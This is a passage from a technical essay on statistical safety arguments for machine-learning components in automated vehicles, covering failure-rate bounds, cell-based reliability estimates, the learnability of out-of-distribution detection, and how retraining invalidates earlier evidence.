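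Engineers can avoid assuming that frames are independent by defining a dangerous pattern over a whole sequence and counting the sequences in which it occurs. Each sequence then counts as one sample, however many frames it has. Salay and colleagues mention one such pattern, failing to detect objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames.

To get from sequences to hours, Betschinske and colleagues describe a product that also comes from ISO 21448:

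rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering events × P(hazardous behaviour | trigger)

For the lane-change predictor, the trigger is a car pulling in ahead, and the hazardous behaviour is a missing or late warning. Suppose the limit is one crash per million hours, cars pull in ten times an hour, and 1% of missed warnings end in a crash. The predictor may then miss at most one warning in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent manoeuvres without a miss, but the highD recordings contain only 5,600 complete lane changes.

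Engineers can measure each factor separately, perhaps using older recordings for the first. If the bounds on the two factors have error probabilities α₁ and α₂, the confidence in the bound on their product is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). But a factor measured with one car may not hold for another. If an automated car leaves larger gaps than the cars in the older recordings did, more drivers may pull in ahead of it.

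### Adding up the error rate cell by cell

An average over test samples weights each situation by how often it appears in the test set. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead divide the input space into small cells and weight each cell by how often it will occur in use:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the component's error rate in that cell, and λ is the overall error rate. For example, suppose ordinary lane keeping makes up 90% of inputs and has an error rate of 0.01%, lane changes make up 9.9% and have an error rate of 0.1%, and abandoned lane changes make up 0.1% and have an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate λ is then 0.039%, and abandoned lane changes contribute more than half of it despite being the rarest input.

 

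The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two samples with different correct answers, and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate Opᵢ from recorded data with a kernel density estimate, which replaces each sample with a small bump and adds up the bumps.
3. Estimate λᵢ by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting wrong answers. The correct answer comes from a labelled sample in the cell. If the cell is empty, it comes from a majority vote of the network's own answers. A cell that contains two different labels gets an error rate of 1.
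4. Add up the products, and combine the variances of the estimates into an upper bound, λ + 1.96 · √variance for 97.5% confidence.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three sets of points in a plane. The last column shows the result of applying the formula from step 4 to their published variances.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated λ | Published bound | Recalculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% | 0.88% |
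| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% | 1.56% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% | 0.80% |

The published bounds fit the formula only if the figures given as variances are standard deviations. Either way, two of the three bounds are far below the test error. If the test points follow the same distribution as the inputs in use, the test error is a fair estimate of λ, so an assessor should be suspicious of a bound so far below it. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. The majority vote may also lower the estimates, because the method records no errors in an empty cell where the network is always wrong.

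Images have too many dimensions for a grid of cells, so Dong and colleagues compress them with an autoencoder, to 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for small photographs, and estimate how common each image is in this embedding space. They then test small regions of pixel space around a random selection of the images and average the error rates, weighting each by how common its image is. Since every region surrounds an existing image, a situation missing from the data adds nothing to the estimate. Engineers would have to add the estimated share of unseen situations separately, assuming an error rate of 1.

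The result depends on seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct answers are at least some measurable distance apart.
- The data represent the inputs in use.
- All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- For images, the selection of regions is the main source of uncertainty.

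Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption often fails, because developers balance their training data, and that the independence of the estimates is hard to justify. The lane-change task also violates the first and third assumptions. Two drivers can move almost identically for two seconds, yet only one may change lanes four seconds later. Many cells would therefore contain both labels, and setting their error rates to 1 would make the bound useless.

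### Why a detection rate does not carry over

If a monitor accepts some unfamiliar inputs, its detection rate on a test set built only from those inputs is zero, regardless of its score on other test sets. A measured m therefore describes only the collection of unfamiliar inputs used in the test. It bounds the rate on the road only if that collection is a random sample of the unfamiliar inputs the car will meet.

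In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study whether an algorithm can learn from familiar data alone to detect unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if an algorithm gets ever closer to the best achievable error as its familiar data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given family. They prove that this is impossible when the family includes all pairs, because the two distributions may overlap. Even without overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their positive results need further conditions, which can hold when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

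*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distributions. Even then, ruling out overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many familiar distributions, which differ between the sampled points.

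Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training sample, because no allowed unfamiliar distribution could have produced them. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many samples they need. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for distributions with smooth densities, and suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have properties like these.

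This rule is a nearest-neighbour monitor with τ as its distance limit, so it gives embedding monitors some theoretical support. But the guarantee depends on the gap, which feature collapse can close completely in an embedding space. Engineers also can't measure the distance to inputs they have never seen.

Developers can avoid estimating m by sampling the outputs that the monitor accepts on the road and checking them afterwards. If 30,000 independent accepted outputs contain no error, the error rate among accepted outputs is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This bound covers familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, but only for the traffic from which the sample came.

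### Confidence outside the calculation

Defenders of embedding evidence can reply that it need not contribute to the bound on the failure rate. The safety case in Kläs and colleagues has two branches. One shows that the failure rate meets a target, and the other shows that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Checking clusters, filling gaps in the data and running a monitor all fit the second branch, where an engineer can defend them without converting them into failures per hour.

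Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, go further and turn confidence from development into a number. Suppose the evidence gives a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some very low value ε. Failure-free operation then raises the confidence that the rate is no higher than the required value p. Since θ leaves much about the failure rate open, the method assumes the worst case that fits it. Here, that means a probability θ that the rate is exactly ε, and otherwise a rate just above p. After n failure-free uses, the confidence that the component meets the requirement is at least

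θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 and p is 1 in 10,000. Then 95% confidence requires about 8,300 failure-free uses if θ is 90%, 32,700 if θ is 50%, and 57,100 if θ is 10%.

The starting confidence can thus replace tens of thousands of tests, so it needs a good justification. Zhao and colleagues propose basing it on sources such as formal verification of the network's robustness. A clustering score does not provide a comparable basis, because only a record of many networks could show how often those with tidy clusters achieve an error rate of 1 in 100,000. Betschinske and colleagues are more cautious about prior knowledge in general, because they find no standard way to convert expert judgement or experience with earlier systems into a starting distribution. Until one exists, they recommend a distribution that favours no failure rate over another.

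### When a bound expires

Retraining can invalidate embedding evidence even if the component behaves exactly as before. Suppose the new network computes the same embedding as the old one but with the first two numbers swapped, and its last layer swaps the matching weights, so every output is unchanged. An input that used to lie on a cluster centre at (4, 1) now has the embedding (1, 4), which is 4.2 units from the stored centre. A monitor with a distance limit of 2 would reject that input.

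After retraining, engineers therefore have to recompute the cluster centres, covariance matrices, density models and distance limits, as well as any coverage record based on the network's own embedding. Counts of named conditions remain valid, and so do coverage records from a separate, unchanged encoder. If engineers retrain only the last layer, the embedding stays the same, but they still have to remeasure the error rate and the monitor's effect.

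To measure the new error rate, engineers need test data that played no part in the retraining. If they used the old test errors to decide what to fix, those samples no longer count as unseen. Road evidence is even harder to replace. Betschinske and colleagues warn that a small software change can shift behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative, and Zhao and colleagues assume a frozen system in an unchanging environment in their calculation. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven two hours a day, takes 150 days to collect three million hours. If the manufacturer retrains the network every three months and restarts the count each time, the count never reaches three million hours.

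A bound can also stop being valid even if the network doesn't change. Dong and colleagues recommend updating the estimates of how often each cell occurs as new data arrive, and redrawing the cells if samples with different labels are closer together than expected. Kläs and colleagues model the share of inputs from outside the ODD as rising over time, as authorities redesign signs and new kinds of buildings and road users appear. In their stop-sign example, if tests bound the failure rate at 0.10% and the target is 0.20%, the argument holds until that share reaches about 0.10%. An engineer who can estimate how fast the share grows can estimate when the safety case will stop holding.
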